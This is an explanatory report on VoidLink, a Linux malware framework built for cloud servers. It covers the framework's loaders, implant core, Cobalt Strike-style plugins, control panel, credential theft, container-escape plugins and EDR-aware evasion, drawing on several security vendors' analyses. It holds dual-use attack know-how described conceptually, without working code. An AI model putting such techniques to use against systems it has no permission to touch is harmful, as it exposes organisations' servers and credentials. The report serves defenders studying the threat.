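# VoidLink: the design and capabilities of a Linux malware framework built for the cloud

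## What VoidLink is and how Check Point found it

VoidLink is a Linux malware framework, a set of malicious programs that work together, accept extensions, and give an intruder lasting, well-hidden control of a machine. Its developers designed it for public clouds, where companies rent servers instead of owning them. Check Point Research, part of the Israeli security company Check Point, first described it publicly in *Unveiling VoidLink* on 13 January 2026.

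### Clouds, containers and Kubernetes

Linux is an operating system that anyone may copy and change for free. That suits a business that starts a thousand servers in the morning and shuts them down at night, because it does not have to buy a licence for each one. Its engineers can also strip the system down to what a single task needs and run it entirely by script. Elastic Security Labs, the research team of the software company Elastic, says Linux runs most of the world's cloud infrastructure. However, a survey by Red Hat (2026), which sells a version of Linux, found that 63% of Linux systems were still on companies' own premises. Red Hat expected the cloud share to grow from 37% to 45% during 2026.

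A cloud machine is usually virtual. A program called a hypervisor divides a physical server in the provider's data centre into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and customers rent as many as they need. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud dominate the market. Customers create, copy and delete machines by sending commands over the network, and prove their identity with a secret key or token. An intruder who finds such a key on one machine may gain control of many others, depending on what the key permits. A rented machine can also look up information about itself from the provider, called instance metadata, such as the region it runs in.

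A container is a smaller, isolated package that holds an application and the files it needs. A virtual machine has its own kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls hardware, files and processes. Containers ordinarily share the kernel of the host they run on, and that kernel keeps them apart by restricting what each one can see and use. This isolation is weaker than the isolation between virtual machines. An attacker who breaks out of one container gains access to the host and can often reach every other container on it.

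Docker is a widely used program for running containers, and Kubernetes manages large numbers of them. Kubernetes spreads containers across a group of machines called a cluster, restarts containers that fail, and adds more when demand rises. Its smallest unit, the pod, holds one container or a few that belong together. CNCF (2026), the foundation behind the Kubernetes project, found in its annual survey that 82% of container users run Kubernetes in production (for live services).

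A tool that works well inside Linux, Docker and Kubernetes therefore suits a very large number of business systems. Security researchers have paid those systems less attention than Windows. Elastic Security Labs calls Linux "comparatively under-researched", and Check Point Research says malware developers and defenders often overlook it.

### Loaders, implants and operators

An intruder needs a way into the target machine, such as a stolen password or an unpatched flaw, before any framework is useful. The intruder then typically runs a loader, a small program that only fetches and starts the next one. The last program in the chain is the implant, which stays on the compromised machine and carries out the intruder's commands.

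The orders come from a command-and-control (C2) server, which can be anywhere on the internet. The implant contacts this server at intervals to collect any waiting orders and return the results of earlier ones. The implant usually opens the connection because firewalls tend to block incoming connections but allow many outgoing ones.

The operator is the person who uses the framework against a target. The operator may not be its developer, since people sell, share, leak and steal such tools. Evidence about who wrote VoidLink therefore does not by itself identify anyone who used it.

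Post-exploitation is what the operator does after getting in, such as exploring the machine, stealing credentials and moving on to other machines. Simple malware, such as a hidden cryptocurrency miner, does the same job wherever it runs. With a framework, the operator chooses what the implant does and can send it plugins, each of which adds one ability while the implant is running. Many frameworks also include a rootkit, software that hides the intruder's files, processes or connections from the system's own tools.

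### Cobalt Strike, the tool Check Point compared it with

Many organisations hire a red team, a group of security staff or contractors who test an organisation's defences by attacking it with permission. Red teams need implants and C2 servers, just as criminals do. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for red teams. Testers can extend its implant, Beacon, with small add-ons called Beacon Object Files, which Beacon loads into memory and runs.

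Check Point Research compared VoidLink to Cobalt Strike because the two handle plugins in much the same way. Both give plugin writers ready-made functions for tasks such as reading a file or opening a network connection, so each plugin can stay small. Check Point thought VoidLink's developers had probably taken the idea from Cobalt Strike. Rhys Downing, in *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, saw a resemblance to Cobalt Strike in the pattern of communication between implant and server. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, placed VoidLink in a longer line of such frameworks that also includes Manjusaka, Alchimist and SuperShell.

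Check Point's *VoidLink*, a blog post for general readers, says that ransomware groups, who lock up a victim's data and demand payment, widely abused Cobalt Strike. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Chinese-Made Malware Framework Targets Linux-Based Cloud Environments* also says that both legitimate testers and cybercriminals use it. VoidLink's resemblance to Cobalt Strike is therefore poor evidence of what VoidLink is for. A good testing tool and a good attack tool need nearly the same features, and the difference is whether the target's owner has agreed to its use. Check Point Research left open whether VoidLink is a penetration-testing product, a tool for the criminal underground or a commission for a single customer.

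### The samples of December 2025

In December 2025, Check Point's researchers identified a small cluster of Linux programs that nobody had described before. *VoidLink* (2026), their second report, published on 20 January, traces the investigation to a compiled copy that someone had submitted by early December to VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through many antivirus engines and shares them with researchers. With its first report, the team published file fingerprints for nine programs, including two loaders and seven implants.

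Many of the samples still contained debug symbols, the names and references that a compiler leaves in a program to help programmers trace faults. Developers usually remove them before release, and malware developers have an extra reason to do so, since the symbols help analysts work out what each part of the program does. The samples also differed from one another, and the changes came quickly. Check Point Research inferred that the malware was still in development and not yet a finished tool in wide use. The samples appeared to come from a Chinese-affiliated development environment, though the team could not establish the exact affiliation. VoidLink was the developers' internal name for the project.

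Leftovers of this kind can also come from carelessness. Downing found verbose debug messages in the implant he studied and took them as a sign that an AI coding agent had written it with little human review. That would explain the leftovers but not the quick succession of different versions, which fits Check Point's interpretation better. Both explanations may well be true.

Check Point Research kept monitoring VoidLink and reported seeing, in near real time, what had looked like a functional development build grow into a full modular framework with new components and its own C2 infrastructure. By the time of the first report, the researchers could describe a working C2 server and the web panel that operators use to direct the implants. The panel offered 37 plugins, and the report's appendix describes 35.

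The developer mistakenly exposed source code and planning documents in an open directory, a folder on a server that anyone could browse. Check Point had first thought VoidLink was a larger effort by an advanced group. After studying these files, it concluded that an AI model had written almost all of VoidLink, probably under one person's direction.

This material left large gaps. Check Point's technical account starts with a loader already running. It describes a plugin that can spread from an infected machine to others, but not how an attacker would reach the first machine. The researchers also could not tell who was meant to use the framework. They had seen no evidence of real-world infections, although Cisco Talos reported victims four weeks later.

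Researchers disagree about how finished VoidLink was. Check Point Research judged most components in the latest samples to be close to completion. Cisco Talos called the framework a "near-production-ready proof of concept", while Downing rejected the label "proof of concept" outright and called the implant deployable. They disagree partly because Downing was judging one implant, which worked and had a real server behind it, while Talos was judging the whole framework, including the systems VoidLink did not yet clearly support.

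### Who has analysed VoidLink, and from what

Five companies have published the main technical analyses, and they did not all have the same material in front of them.

- **13 January 2026.** Check Point Research published its first report, based on the samples, the plugins, and the C2 server and panel.
- **16 January 2026.** The cloud security company Sysdig published Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026). Its researchers took up Check Point's discovery and examined the binaries, the compiled programs, concentrating on the loaders and the rootkit.
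- **20 January 2026.** Check Point Research published its second report, on how the developer had built VoidLink. This one drew on the exposed source code and planning documents.
- **9 February 2026.** Ontinue published the analysis by Downing, who worked from a single implant file. The date comes from a news aggregator's page, ThreatCluster's *VoidLink Malware Targets Cloud and Enterprise Systems*.
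- **10 February 2026.** Cisco Talos published its account of a group that it tracks as UAT-9921 and that it had observed using VoidLink. It drew on its own tracking of intrusions as well as on the framework. Talos also found signs of a Windows version but could not obtain a sample.
- **March 2026.** Elastic Security Labs, in *Illuminating VoidLink*, analysed a data dump that it had come across during an investigation. The dump held source code, compiled files and deployment scripts for the rootkit. The detection signature that accompanies the analysis bears the date 12 March.

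*UAT-9921*, an entry in the malware catalogue Malpedia, also lists an 11 February article by Isovalent, a company that makes networking and security software for cloud systems.

All five companies sell security products or services, and several of their analyses also promote those products. Check Point Research ends its first report by naming two Check Point products that protect against VoidLink, Sysdig tells customers that its product already detects the malware, and Cisco Talos lists the Cisco detections. Such companies benefit when a threat sounds formidable, so phrases like Check Point's "impressive piece of software" or Talos's "defense contractor grade" deserve less weight than findings about what the code does, which another team with the same files can check.

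Other teams have partly checked Check Point's findings. Sysdig and Downing confirmed that the implant recognises cloud providers and containers, and that it chooses its rootkit according to the kernel version. But Downing's file is one of the seven implants on Check Point's list, so his agreement shows that two teams read the same program in the same way, not that VoidLink was found a second time.

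Elastic Security Labs examined new files, which it attributes to the same Chinese-speaking developer or group based on the Chinese comments in the code and the servers involved. One server address in these files also appears in the programs that Sysdig and Downing examined, which is a solid link between the three sets of evidence. Cisco Talos's evidence differs most from the others' because its researchers encountered VoidLink in actual intrusions. Talos knew of VoidLink-related victims from September 2025, about two months before the late-November start that Check Point inferred from the exposed files. Talos did not think these dates necessarily conflict, because it assessed that the exposed files record the development of version 2.0, while the earlier activity involved version 1.0.

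## The modular design: loaders, core, plugins and control panel

Engineers call a program modular when its parts fit together in a fixed way, so that someone can change one part without rewriting the rest. Malware analysts usually use the term more narrowly, for an implant with a small, stable core that keeps running on the compromised machine while the operator adds or removes abilities.

VoidLink meets this definition. Check Point Research found that operators can load, swap or remove plugins on demand, and that the developers can add abilities without changing the core. According to Cisco Talos, the framework can also generate implants with selected plugins built in, so an operator can include what the job will probably need before an attack and send the rest later.

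### The loaders

Check Point Research describes a two-stage loader, while Sysdig describes a three-stage delivery because it also counts the implant. The two companies published identical fingerprints for the loaders, so they examined the same two files.

Each loader is about 9 kilobytes. The first contacts the C2 server, then downloads and starts the second, which does the same for the 1.2-megabyte implant. If a poor connection interrupts the implant's download, the second loader can resume it where it stopped. Sysdig found the two loaders otherwise much alike. Both run what they download in memory without saving it to disk, which helps hide the infection.

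Sysdig thinks the developers deliberately kept the first loader simple because a small program attracts less scrutiny and leaves fewer traces. The developers can also update the file it fetches from a server without changing the loader.

The number of stages is a poor guide to how advanced a piece of malware is. *Characterizing and Codifying Malware Sophistication* (2026) mentions a malware family, KANDYKORN, that has five stages. Such figures are comparable only if everyone counts the same way, and Check Point and Sysdig counted the stages differently even for the same files.

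### The core

According to Check Point Research, the core keeps the implant stable and manages its state, that is, its current settings and the information it has collected so far. It also handles communication with the C2 server and carries out tasks, which are individual orders from the operator.

For example, if the operator asks for a list of the programs running on a machine, the core passes the request to the command or plugin that can produce the list, then sends back the result.

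Downing found a similar arrangement in the implant he studied. At startup the implant sets up a registry, which keeps track of the available modules, and then loads four core components:

- a task router, which passes each command to the part that can carry it out
- a stealth manager, which handles evasion
- an injection manager, which runs code
- a debugger detector, which looks for tools that analysts use to study a running program

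His list differs from Check Point's because he named the components of one file, while Check Point summarized what the core does. The two accounts are compatible, and the task router directly matches one of the three jobs Check Point attributes to the core.

Two of the four components Downing identifies exist to avoid detection or analysis. Developers tend to put whatever they expect to need on every machine into a core, so VoidLink's developers apparently saw hiding as a basic function.

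S2W's *VoidLink* (2026), a summary of the South Korean threat intelligence company's analysis, reports that the core can by default browse files, run any code the operator supplies, scan, steal credentials and collect system information. An implant is therefore a usable backdoor even without plugins, and the core is "small" only in comparison with the whole framework.

The implant also varies in size, and Sysdig examined builds of 1.2, 1.9 and 5.1 megabytes. The 1.9-megabyte build carries its own rootkit files, while the smallest requests them from the server. The largest contains its debug symbols, which made it especially useful to Sysdig's analysts.

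### The plugin interface and its resemblance to Cobalt Strike

When the implant starts, it sets up a table of functions that plugins can use. Check Point Research found that these functions let plugins work with files and network connections, start other programs, look up routines in shared libraries and write messages to the operator's console. Plugin developers need to know this table but not how the core works internally.

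A fixed interface also lets developers write the parts in different languages. Talos reports that the implant is written in Zig, a fairly uncommon language, the plugins in C, and the server in Go. According to Check Point Research, the exposed planning documents assign Zig to a "Core Team", C to an "Arsenal Team" and Go to a "Backend Team", although one person probably directed the whole project.

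VoidLink's plugins share an unusual form with Cobalt Strike's. *Beacon Object Files*, a page of Cobalt Strike's documentation, defines a Beacon Object File as a compiled C program that follows a convention allowing it to run inside Beacon and use Beacon's internal functions.

An object file is compiled machine code with gaps wherever it refers to functions defined elsewhere. Normally a separate program, the linker, fills these gaps and produces a program that can run by itself. Cobalt Strike does the linking itself and connects the object file to Beacon's functions. VoidLink's plugins are also object files, in the Linux format, and become usable only when VoidLink links them and loads them into memory.

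Sysdig found that VoidLink's developers called their interface "BeaconAPI", which supports the comparison with Cobalt Strike. The name alone would be weak evidence, because security researchers also use "beacon" for any implant that checks in with a server. Together with the object files, though, it makes Check Point's inference that the developers took the idea from Cobalt Strike fairly safe.

Cobalt Strike's older extension methods start a new process for each action and inject code into it, which gives defenders more to notice. An object file instead runs inside the existing Beacon process. It is also much smaller, which matters when the implant has only a slow connection to its server. In Cobalt Strike's example, a tool for gaining higher privileges takes up more than 100 kilobytes in an older format and less than 3 as an object file.

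If an object file crashes, it can crash Beacon too, and the operator loses access to the machine. An object file also blocks Beacon's other tasks while it runs, so Cobalt Strike recommends object files only for short jobs.

VoidLink probably faces the same risk of crashes, though S2W says its design includes ways to recover from errors. VoidLink also uses plugins for jobs that can run for hours, such as an interactive terminal and network tunnels. Check Point does not explain how the core keeps these jobs from blocking everything else.

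### What the plugins do

Check Point Research sorts the plugins into six categories. It does not assign every plugin to a category, so the counts in this table are based on its description of what each plugin does. The last column leaves out plugins that do not work and counts each group of near-duplicates once.

| Category | Purpose | Listed | Distinct and working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learning about the machine, its users and programs, and the network around it | 12 | 9 |
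| Cloud | Exploring container systems and looking for ways out of a container | 3 | 3 |
| Credential harvesting | Collecting passwords, keys, tokens and browser cookies | 7 | 6 |
| Utilities and lateral movement | Working on the machine from a distance, passing traffic through it and reaching others | 5 | 5 |
| Persistence | Making sure that the implant starts again, for instance after a reboot | 3 | 3 |
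| Anti-forensics | Removing or falsifying traces of the intrusion | 3 | 3 |
| Test file and faulty exploit | None in practice | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **35** | **29** |

Reconnaissance is the largest category because it consists of many small jobs. One plugin lists user accounts, another lists disks, and another maps nearby machines. An operator needs this information to decide what to do next.

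The credential plugins search for secrets stored by Linux users and programs, including keys for SSH, the usual way to log in to a Linux machine remotely, and passwords for Git, which programmers use to manage source code. Some of the plugins would find little on a typical server. One of these takes saved passwords and cookies from the Chrome and Firefox browsers, and another reads the keyring, where a desktop system stores its user's passwords.

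Talos noted the many plugins for Linux desktops, which malware seldom targets because relatively few people use them. According to Check Point, the plugins are there because developers and administrators use such computers to manage cloud systems. Their credentials may be worth more to an intruder than those on any single server.

The utilities include a file manager, a remote terminal and tools that route the operator's traffic through the compromised machine to internal services. They also include the plugin that spreads by itself, which tries to log in to machines the compromised one has a record of.

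Talos calls the plugins "standard", and Sysdig says that VoidLink's individual techniques are well documented. Both are more impressed by how the framework combines them. Check Point puts more weight on the number of features.

### Counting the plugins

The appendix to Check Point Research's first report lists 35 plugins, two fewer than the 37 in the panel, and S2W also counts 35.

One of the 35 plugins is a test file that does nothing. Another is an exploit for Dirty Pipe, a Linux kernel flaw that became public in 2022. Check Point says this one would not work because it was compiled for the Mac. Without these two, 33 remain.

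Some of the 33 plugins do nearly the same thing. The SSH key collector, the port scanner and the tool that identifies network services each come in an ordinary and a "stealth" version. Two more plugins record basic facts such as the machine's name and the current user. They have "hello" in their names, as programmers' first examples often do, so they may be samples for plugin writers. Counting each of these four pairs once leaves 29.

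These figures are all correct, but they are based on different ways of counting. The panel's 37 is the number of items an operator could select, while 29 is closer to the number of different things the plugins could do. If a stealth version is considered a separate ability, 32 is also a reasonable count.

Plugin counts can also mislead when people compare frameworks. Check Point Research's *Cracking ValleyRAT* (2025) examined a Windows backdoor with 19 main plugins, each in a 32-bit and a 64-bit version, for a total of 38 files. ValleyRAT therefore has either one more plugin than VoidLink's panel or about half as many, depending on whether the two versions are counted separately. One of the 19 also duplicates another in a different file format.

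A plugin count measures how many ready-made tools a framework offers at one moment. It leaves out the abilities in the core, which in VoidLink include scanning and credential theft, and any plugins that operators write themselves and upload through the panel.

Some of VoidLink's plugins are more useful than others. Several return a single list, whereas the remote terminal runs any command the operator types. An operator could do much of the reconnaissance by hand with the terminal alone, so the specialised plugins mainly save time.

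The number of modules also doesn't measure how much harm a framework does. Check Point Research's *Cavern Manticore* (2026) describes a framework that a group linked to Iran used against Israeli organisations. The researchers recovered only five modules for exploring and exploiting a victim's systems, and those were enough for intrusions.

### The C2 server and the control panel

The operator works through a website that the C2 server provides. Its text is in Chinese, but Check Point Research found the layout familiar from other C2 software. A menu on the left divides the pages into three groups:

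- **Dashboard** has pages for the list of implants, a terminal and the builder.
- **Attack** has seven pages, which cover reconnaissance, credentials, persistence, lateral movement, process injection (running code inside another program), hidden modules and wiping evidence.
- **Infrastructure** has pages for tunnels, files, plugins, tasks and setup.

An operator uses the builder to create new versions of the implant, choosing its abilities, how cautiously it behaves, and how often it checks in with the server. More frequent check-ins let orders take effect sooner but give defenders more traffic to notice. The operator can change all these settings while the implant is running.

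The plugin page lists the available plugins by category and lets operators send the ones they choose to selected victims. The attack pages suggest that the developers wanted operators to be able to do routine work without typing commands. Someone who lacked the skill to write any of VoidLink's code could still use much of the framework.

According to Talos, the server can also compile plugins on demand to support different Linux distributions. Distributions are versions of Linux, and a program compiled for one may not run on another. Sysdig found that the server also builds the rootkit's kernel component to match each target, and knew of no earlier malware that did this.

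Talos also reports two features that Check Point does not mention: three user roles (SuperAdmin, Operator and Viewer) and a log of all actions. Talos does not list what each role may do, but it says that people other than operators can oversee the work, presumably through the Viewer role.

Talos seldom sees such roles in similar frameworks and considers them crucial for operations that need legal and corporate oversight. This is one reason it did not rule out that the intrusions it observed were red team exercises. The features are weak evidence of that, though, because user roles and activity logs are common in ordinary business software, and a criminal group with several members could use them too.

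The oversight may also have been incomplete in practice. Talos found that the people using VoidLink had tools to interact with implants without going through the C2 server. If the server keeps the record, those interactions may be missing from it.

### Communication channels and relaying

VoidLink can communicate over ordinary web traffic (HTTP/1.1 and HTTP/2), WebSocket (a web connection that stays open), DNS (the system that looks up internet addresses) and ICMP (the protocol behind the "ping" test). The developers' own protocol, VoidStream, handles encryption and reads the messages on all of these channels, so the rest of the implant does not depend on which one is in use. Sysdig found a setting for switching between channels during operation. Other modules disguise the traffic as normal web use.

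The samples that Check Point Research analysed also contained unfinished code that would let infected machines pass messages to each other. A machine without internet access could then receive orders through one that has it. Many companies keep their most important servers off the internet, so this would extend an operator's reach considerably.

Four weeks later, Talos said VoidLink can relay between implants and queue messages it fails to deliver. The developers may have finished the relaying feature in the meantime. But Talos does not say it saw relaying in an intrusion, so it may have been describing the design.

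### What modularity gives operators and costs defenders

An operator can start with a fairly plain implant and send more plugins after learning what kind of machine it is on, so they don't have to guess in advance what a target will require. Developers can also fix or replace one plugin without rebuilding everything else.

A modular design also limits what defenders can recover from any one victim, because an investigation of a machine cannot find plugins that the operator never sent to it. Check Point Research lists this among the advantages of the framework used against Israeli organisations.

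ValleyRAT shows how much a modular design can hide from researchers. An infected machine first receives only a simple module, and the attacker then decides whether the victim is interesting enough to receive more. Attackers usually don't send more to malware laboratories, so Check Point Research found that most earlier publications on ValleyRAT covered only the plugins that operators had happened to deliver, often just one or two. Its researchers could describe all 19 plugins only because someone had leaked the program that attackers use to build the malware.

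Check Point had access to the control panel and could describe 35 plugins. Downing, who worked from one implant file, names two, both for attacking container systems. An organisation that finds VoidLink on a server would be in a position closer to Downing's, so it could not assume that the plugins it recovers are the only ones the operator used.

Modularity also helps defenders. Different operations may use different plugins, but they rely on much the same core, so a method that detects the core can work against all of them until the developers change the core. Analysts can also use shared code to connect separate attacks. *Characterizing and Codifying Malware Sophistication* notes that, for this reason, making code easy to maintain can conflict with an attacker's wish to stay anonymous.

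Such connections point to the developer more reliably than to the operator. The same paper mentions WikiLoader, a modular malware family whose makers are thought to have sold it to several groups. Check Point found roughly 6,000 ValleyRAT samples over a year, about 85% of them from the last six months, after the builder had become public. It concluded that analysts could no longer easily attribute new ValleyRAT attacks to particular Chinese-speaking groups. VoidLink's source code was also in an open directory for a time, so people unconnected to its developer may have copies.

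## What "cloud-first" means in VoidLink

Check Point Research calls VoidLink "cloud-first", and Cisco Talos calls it "cloud-aware". Neither company defines its term, and malware could earn such a label in three ways:

- **It runs on cloud machines.** Almost any Linux malware can do this, because a rented Linux server is still a Linux server.
- **It recognises the cloud it is in.** The malware finds out which provider owns the machine, or whether it is inside a container, and may act on that information.
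- **It attacks the account or cluster behind the machine.** A customer's account with a provider controls the machines the customer rents there, and a Kubernetes cluster may run hundreds of containers. Control of either is usually worth far more than control of one machine.

VoidLink detects the environment it is running in and has tools for attacking containers and clusters. The evidence that it attacks cloud provider accounts is weaker. It collects keys that may give access to these accounts, but none of the main analyses describes a component that uses them.

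In its blog post for general readers, Check Point adds that VoidLink's developers seem to have designed it for the cloud from the start, whereas other malware authors adapted older tools. Consistent with this, the provider checks are built into the implant rather than added by an optional plugin. But Check Point later found signs that the developer had started from a small existing codebase, and does not say what that code was for.

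### Recognising the provider and the container

Check Point Research found that the implant recognises five cloud providers: AWS, Google Cloud, Azure, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. The developers planned to add Huawei and two smaller American providers, DigitalOcean and Vultr. The list reveals little about the intended victims because it covers the largest providers in both the West and China.

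Downing found the same five in the implant he studied. Sysdig lists detection methods for only four and leaves out Azure. The difference may not mean much. According to Downing, the implant looks for Azure at the same network address as AWS, so an analyst could easily count the two as one.

The implant identifies the cloud provider through the machine's instance metadata. Downing found that it also retrieves the machine's ID, type, region and zone. Check Point adds that the implant identifies the hypervisor and checks whether it is running in a Docker container or a Kubernetes pod. Downing also saw a check for Podman, an alternative to Docker.

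These facts help an operator judge how valuable a machine is. The machine's type shows roughly how much computing power the customer is paying for, which may hint at its job. The operator can use the provider's name to work out which keys to look for.

They also help an operator judge how long access will last. Kubernetes may replace a container at any moment, and a company may delete a virtual machine when demand falls, so even malware that survives a reboot can be lost. An intruder who wants to stay for months needs to reach something more permanent, such as the host running the container or a set of credentials.

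*Check Point Research* (Underhill, 2026), an article for the news site eSecurity Planet, quotes an email in which Check Point gave VoidLink's cloud awareness as one reason to think its developers intended it for long-term access and perhaps espionage. The argument for long-term access is good, but espionage is less certain because criminals who sell access or extort companies also benefit from staying unnoticed.

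Check Point says that VoidLink tailors its behaviour to its environment, and Downing says that it chooses ways of hiding and surviving to suit each cloud provider. Neither gives an example of it behaving differently on two providers, such as Azure and AWS. The adaptations they describe in detail depend on the kernel version and installed security products, which vary between Linux machines whether or not they are in the cloud. Its response to containers is more specific, since Downing found that the implant loads its escape plugins when it detects that it is inside one.

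### Keys to cloud accounts

Sven Rath, the Check Point researcher who found the first sample, told the podcast Cybersecurity Today that attackers have to adapt to where companies now keep their data. In a traditional company network, a few central servers held most of it. Now it is spread across cloud systems and Linux servers that may not share a network.

An intruder often cannot reach such data by moving from one machine to the next, but a stolen key may work from anywhere on the internet. Shutting down the infected server does not cancel a copied key. Sysdig advises organisations that find signs of VoidLink to replace their SSH keys, AWS credentials and Kubernetes tokens.

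VoidLink looks for some of these secrets in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers often put keys there to avoid writing them into the program's code. One plugin searches these settings for keys and tokens for any service.

Downing's findings are narrower than his statement that VoidLink goes after all the cloud providers. He reports that the implant looks for AWS access keys. For Google Cloud, he lists only the project name and region, which help identify an account but do not give access to it. For Alibaba and Tencent, he lists only the metadata requests that identify the environment.

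Instance metadata can also include credentials. A customer can give a machine a role that grants permissions, such as reading certain stored files, and programs on the machine can get temporary credentials for that role from the metadata service. Malware that requests these credentials can act with the same permissions.

Downing's summary lists metadata as one of the places where VoidLink harvests credentials. His detailed analysis contradicts this for AWS, where the implant does not request the role's credentials and instead relies on keys in environment variables. He describes the other metadata requests as a way of identifying the machine's surroundings. This finding comes from a single implant, so other builds may behave differently.

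Other Linux malware does take credentials this way. SC Media's *Winnti backdoor harvests cloud metadata tokens*, which relays a report by Cyber Press, describes a backdoor attributed to the hacking group APT41 that queries the metadata services of AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and Alibaba for access tokens and identity information. It targets the account behind the machine more directly than the VoidLink implant Downing examined, although VoidLink is a much larger framework.

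### From a container to its host or cluster

Three of VoidLink's plugins deal specifically with containers. According to Check Point's appendix:

- The Docker plugin checks for known ways of breaking out of a container, tries them, and sends any interesting results to the server.
- A Kubernetes plugin looks for ways to leave a pod or gain more privileges, and reports what it finds.
- Another Kubernetes plugin lists the parts of the cluster that the intruder can already see.

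Downing says the second of these plugins gains extra privileges itself. Check Point describes it as a helper that reports possible ways to gain them, which would leave the next step to the operator. The difference affects how much skill an operator needs.

Sysdig and Downing both say that these plugins depend largely on misconfiguration. Sysdig says they probably look for weaknesses such as containers with unnecessary privileges, containers that can reach sensitive files on the host, and accounts with overly broad permissions. It also thinks the Docker plugin checks whether kernel exploits would work. Sysdig describes these checks as "likely", so they are partly informed guesses.

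Rath said the framework contained no new techniques. A carefully configured container on an up-to-date host should therefore resist these plugins much better than a carelessly configured one. A company with thousands of containers may still be at risk, since one weak container can be enough for an attacker.

The implant also collects Kubernetes service account tokens. Kubernetes gives these to pods so the programs inside can send requests to the cluster, for example to find other services. Downing says such a token can give access to the whole cluster, but this is true only if an administrator has given the account very broad permissions. A token with narrow permissions may be almost useless to an intruder.

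These abilities are the best evidence that VoidLink attacks more than the machine it is on. An operator may break out of the container to the host, or use a powerful token without breaking out, and in either case access no longer depends on that container continuing to run.

### Software engineers and the supply chain

VoidLink collects credentials for Git as well as for cloud services. Check Point Research took this as a sign that software engineers might be targets, either for espionage or for a future supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software before it reaches its users.

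Someone with stolen Git credentials can read a company's private source code and, if the account has permission, change it. Underhill adds that the credentials VoidLink steals could also give access to build pipelines, the automated systems that turn source code into finished software and release it. A malicious change could then reach every customer who installs the next version, so compromising one developer might let an attacker reach thousands of companies.

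The Git credentials alone are weak evidence that engineers were the intended victims. Servers often hold them too, because they download code automatically, and a general credential collector would probably include Git anyway. The desktop plugins are better evidence, since they suit the computers that developers and administrators use. Check Point's wording is cautious, and its researchers told Cybersecurity Today that at first they did not really know who the victims might be.

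Attacks on developers became a larger problem in the same period. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), an article from Google's security researchers, reports that most of the highest-impact supply-chain attacks in 2025 and early 2026 involved code repositories, developer tools or the ready-made components that programmers build into their software. It also cites figures from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, showing that the number of malicious open-source packages identified rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025.

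In a campaign from February to May 2026, a group that Google tracks as UNC6780 tampered with open-source packages to spread programs that steal credentials. It then sold what it stole or worked with ransomware and extortion groups. Ordinary criminals can therefore make money by stealing from developers, so VoidLink's targeting of developer credentials does not by itself point to a spy agency.

Attacks on open-source packages are usually conspicuous, and defenders often discover them quickly. VoidLink's emphasis on long, hidden access seems better suited to a rarer kind of supply-chain attack, in which the intruder alters a particular company's own software. Vanderlee and Carrera describe how North Korean hackers reportedly compromised a developer's machine and used it to insert code into a cryptocurrency service. The eventual theft was worth about $1.4 billion. Vanderlee and Carrera do not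 connect VoidLink with this attack or the others they describe, but the case shows why Check Point was concerned about a tool that could compromise a developer's computer.

### How well the label fits

Most of the 35 plugins that Check Point lists would be as useful on a company's own server as on a rented cloud server. They list users, copy files, scan networks and erase logs. The three container plugins are not strictly cloud tools either, since many companies run Docker and Kubernetes on their own hardware. Check Point lists the container plugins under "Cloud", but the developers' control panel has a category for containers and none for the cloud.

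None of the plugins Check Point lists acts on a customer's cloud account, for example by copying data from online storage or creating new machines. An operator could do these things with other software, using the keys VoidLink steals.

The plugin list understates how much of VoidLink concerns the cloud, because the implant recognises cloud providers and collects cluster tokens without any plugin. Check Point's researchers told Cybersecurity Today that a focus on clouds and containers was very rare, even in malware for Windows. In its second report, Check Point Research lists the modules for exploring clouds and working inside containers among the features that had first made VoidLink look like the work of an advanced group.

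"Cloud-first" is a reasonable way to compare VoidLink with other malware, but it implies more than the published analyses support. Talos's term, "cloud-aware", is more precise. Talos saw VoidLink's cloud awareness, together with its operators' habit of scanning whole blocks of network addresses, as a sign that the operators were not targeting particular organisations.

### Vmcloudoor, a backdoor for Chinese clouds

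*Vmcloudoor* (2026), published by the security company ExaTrack on 19 November, describes a more recently discovered Linux backdoor that is adapted more closely to individual providers than VoidLink. It is made for virtual machines on Chinese clouds, mainly Alibaba's but also Tencent's and Huawei's.

Cloud providers often install small programs, called agents, on the machines they rent out, for tasks such as monitoring and maintenance. Vmcloudoor looks for these agents to identify the provider. It then gives itself a name and a folder that resemble the provider's own, so an administrator who sees it may think it belongs there. If it recognises none of the three providers, it poses as part of the Linux kernel.

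Vmcloudoor also communicates through services that many Chinese companies use every day. It fetches its settings from Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, and its commands from storage that the attacker keeps on Alibaba Cloud.

ExaTrack does not explain how the backdoor gets onto a machine, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of the research, *Vmcloudoor Hides in China’s Clouds by Posing as the Provider’s Own Agent* (2026). ExaTrack suspects that a Chinese penetration tester wrote the backdoor, so it may be another tool for authorised testing.

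Vmcloudoor is much simpler than VoidLink. It can run commands, transfer files and describe the machine, but none of its known tasks are for breaking out of containers. It also recognises fewer providers, though it changes its disguise to suit each one. Published accounts of VoidLink lack this kind of concrete example of how it adapts to different clouds.

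## How VoidLink hides, and how it can be detected

VoidLink hides in five main ways, and each works against a different kind of observer:

- **Adaptive stealth** changes the implant's behaviour to suit the defences on a machine.
- **Rootkits** make the system's own tools leave out the intruder's files, programs and connections.
- **Traffic disguise** makes the implant's messages look like ordinary web use to anyone watching the network.
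- **Anti-analysis features** make it harder for researchers to study the program.
- **Trace removal** deletes or falsifies the records that an investigator would look at afterwards.

### Adaptive stealth

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records what programs do and raises an alarm when the pattern looks suspicious. Check Point Research found that VoidLink looks for EDR products and for measures that protect the kernel against tampering as soon as it starts. It then calculates a risk score for the machine and suggests an evasion strategy, which other parts of the framework take into account.

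Check Point's example is a port scan, in which an intruder tries many network ports (numbered entry points) to see which services respond. A fast scan causes a burst of connections that monitoring software can easily detect. If VoidLink has found monitoring and rates the risk as fairly high, it scans more slowly and with more control. On machines with little monitoring, it prioritizes speed, according to Check Point's blog post.

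Sysdig found this logic in the compiled implant and lists eleven products that VoidLink recognises, including commercial EDR software from CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, free tools such as Falco and ClamAV, and Alibaba's security agent. Cisco Talos also reports that VoidLink detects EDR products and adapts its evasion to them, so this part of Check Point's account is well supported.

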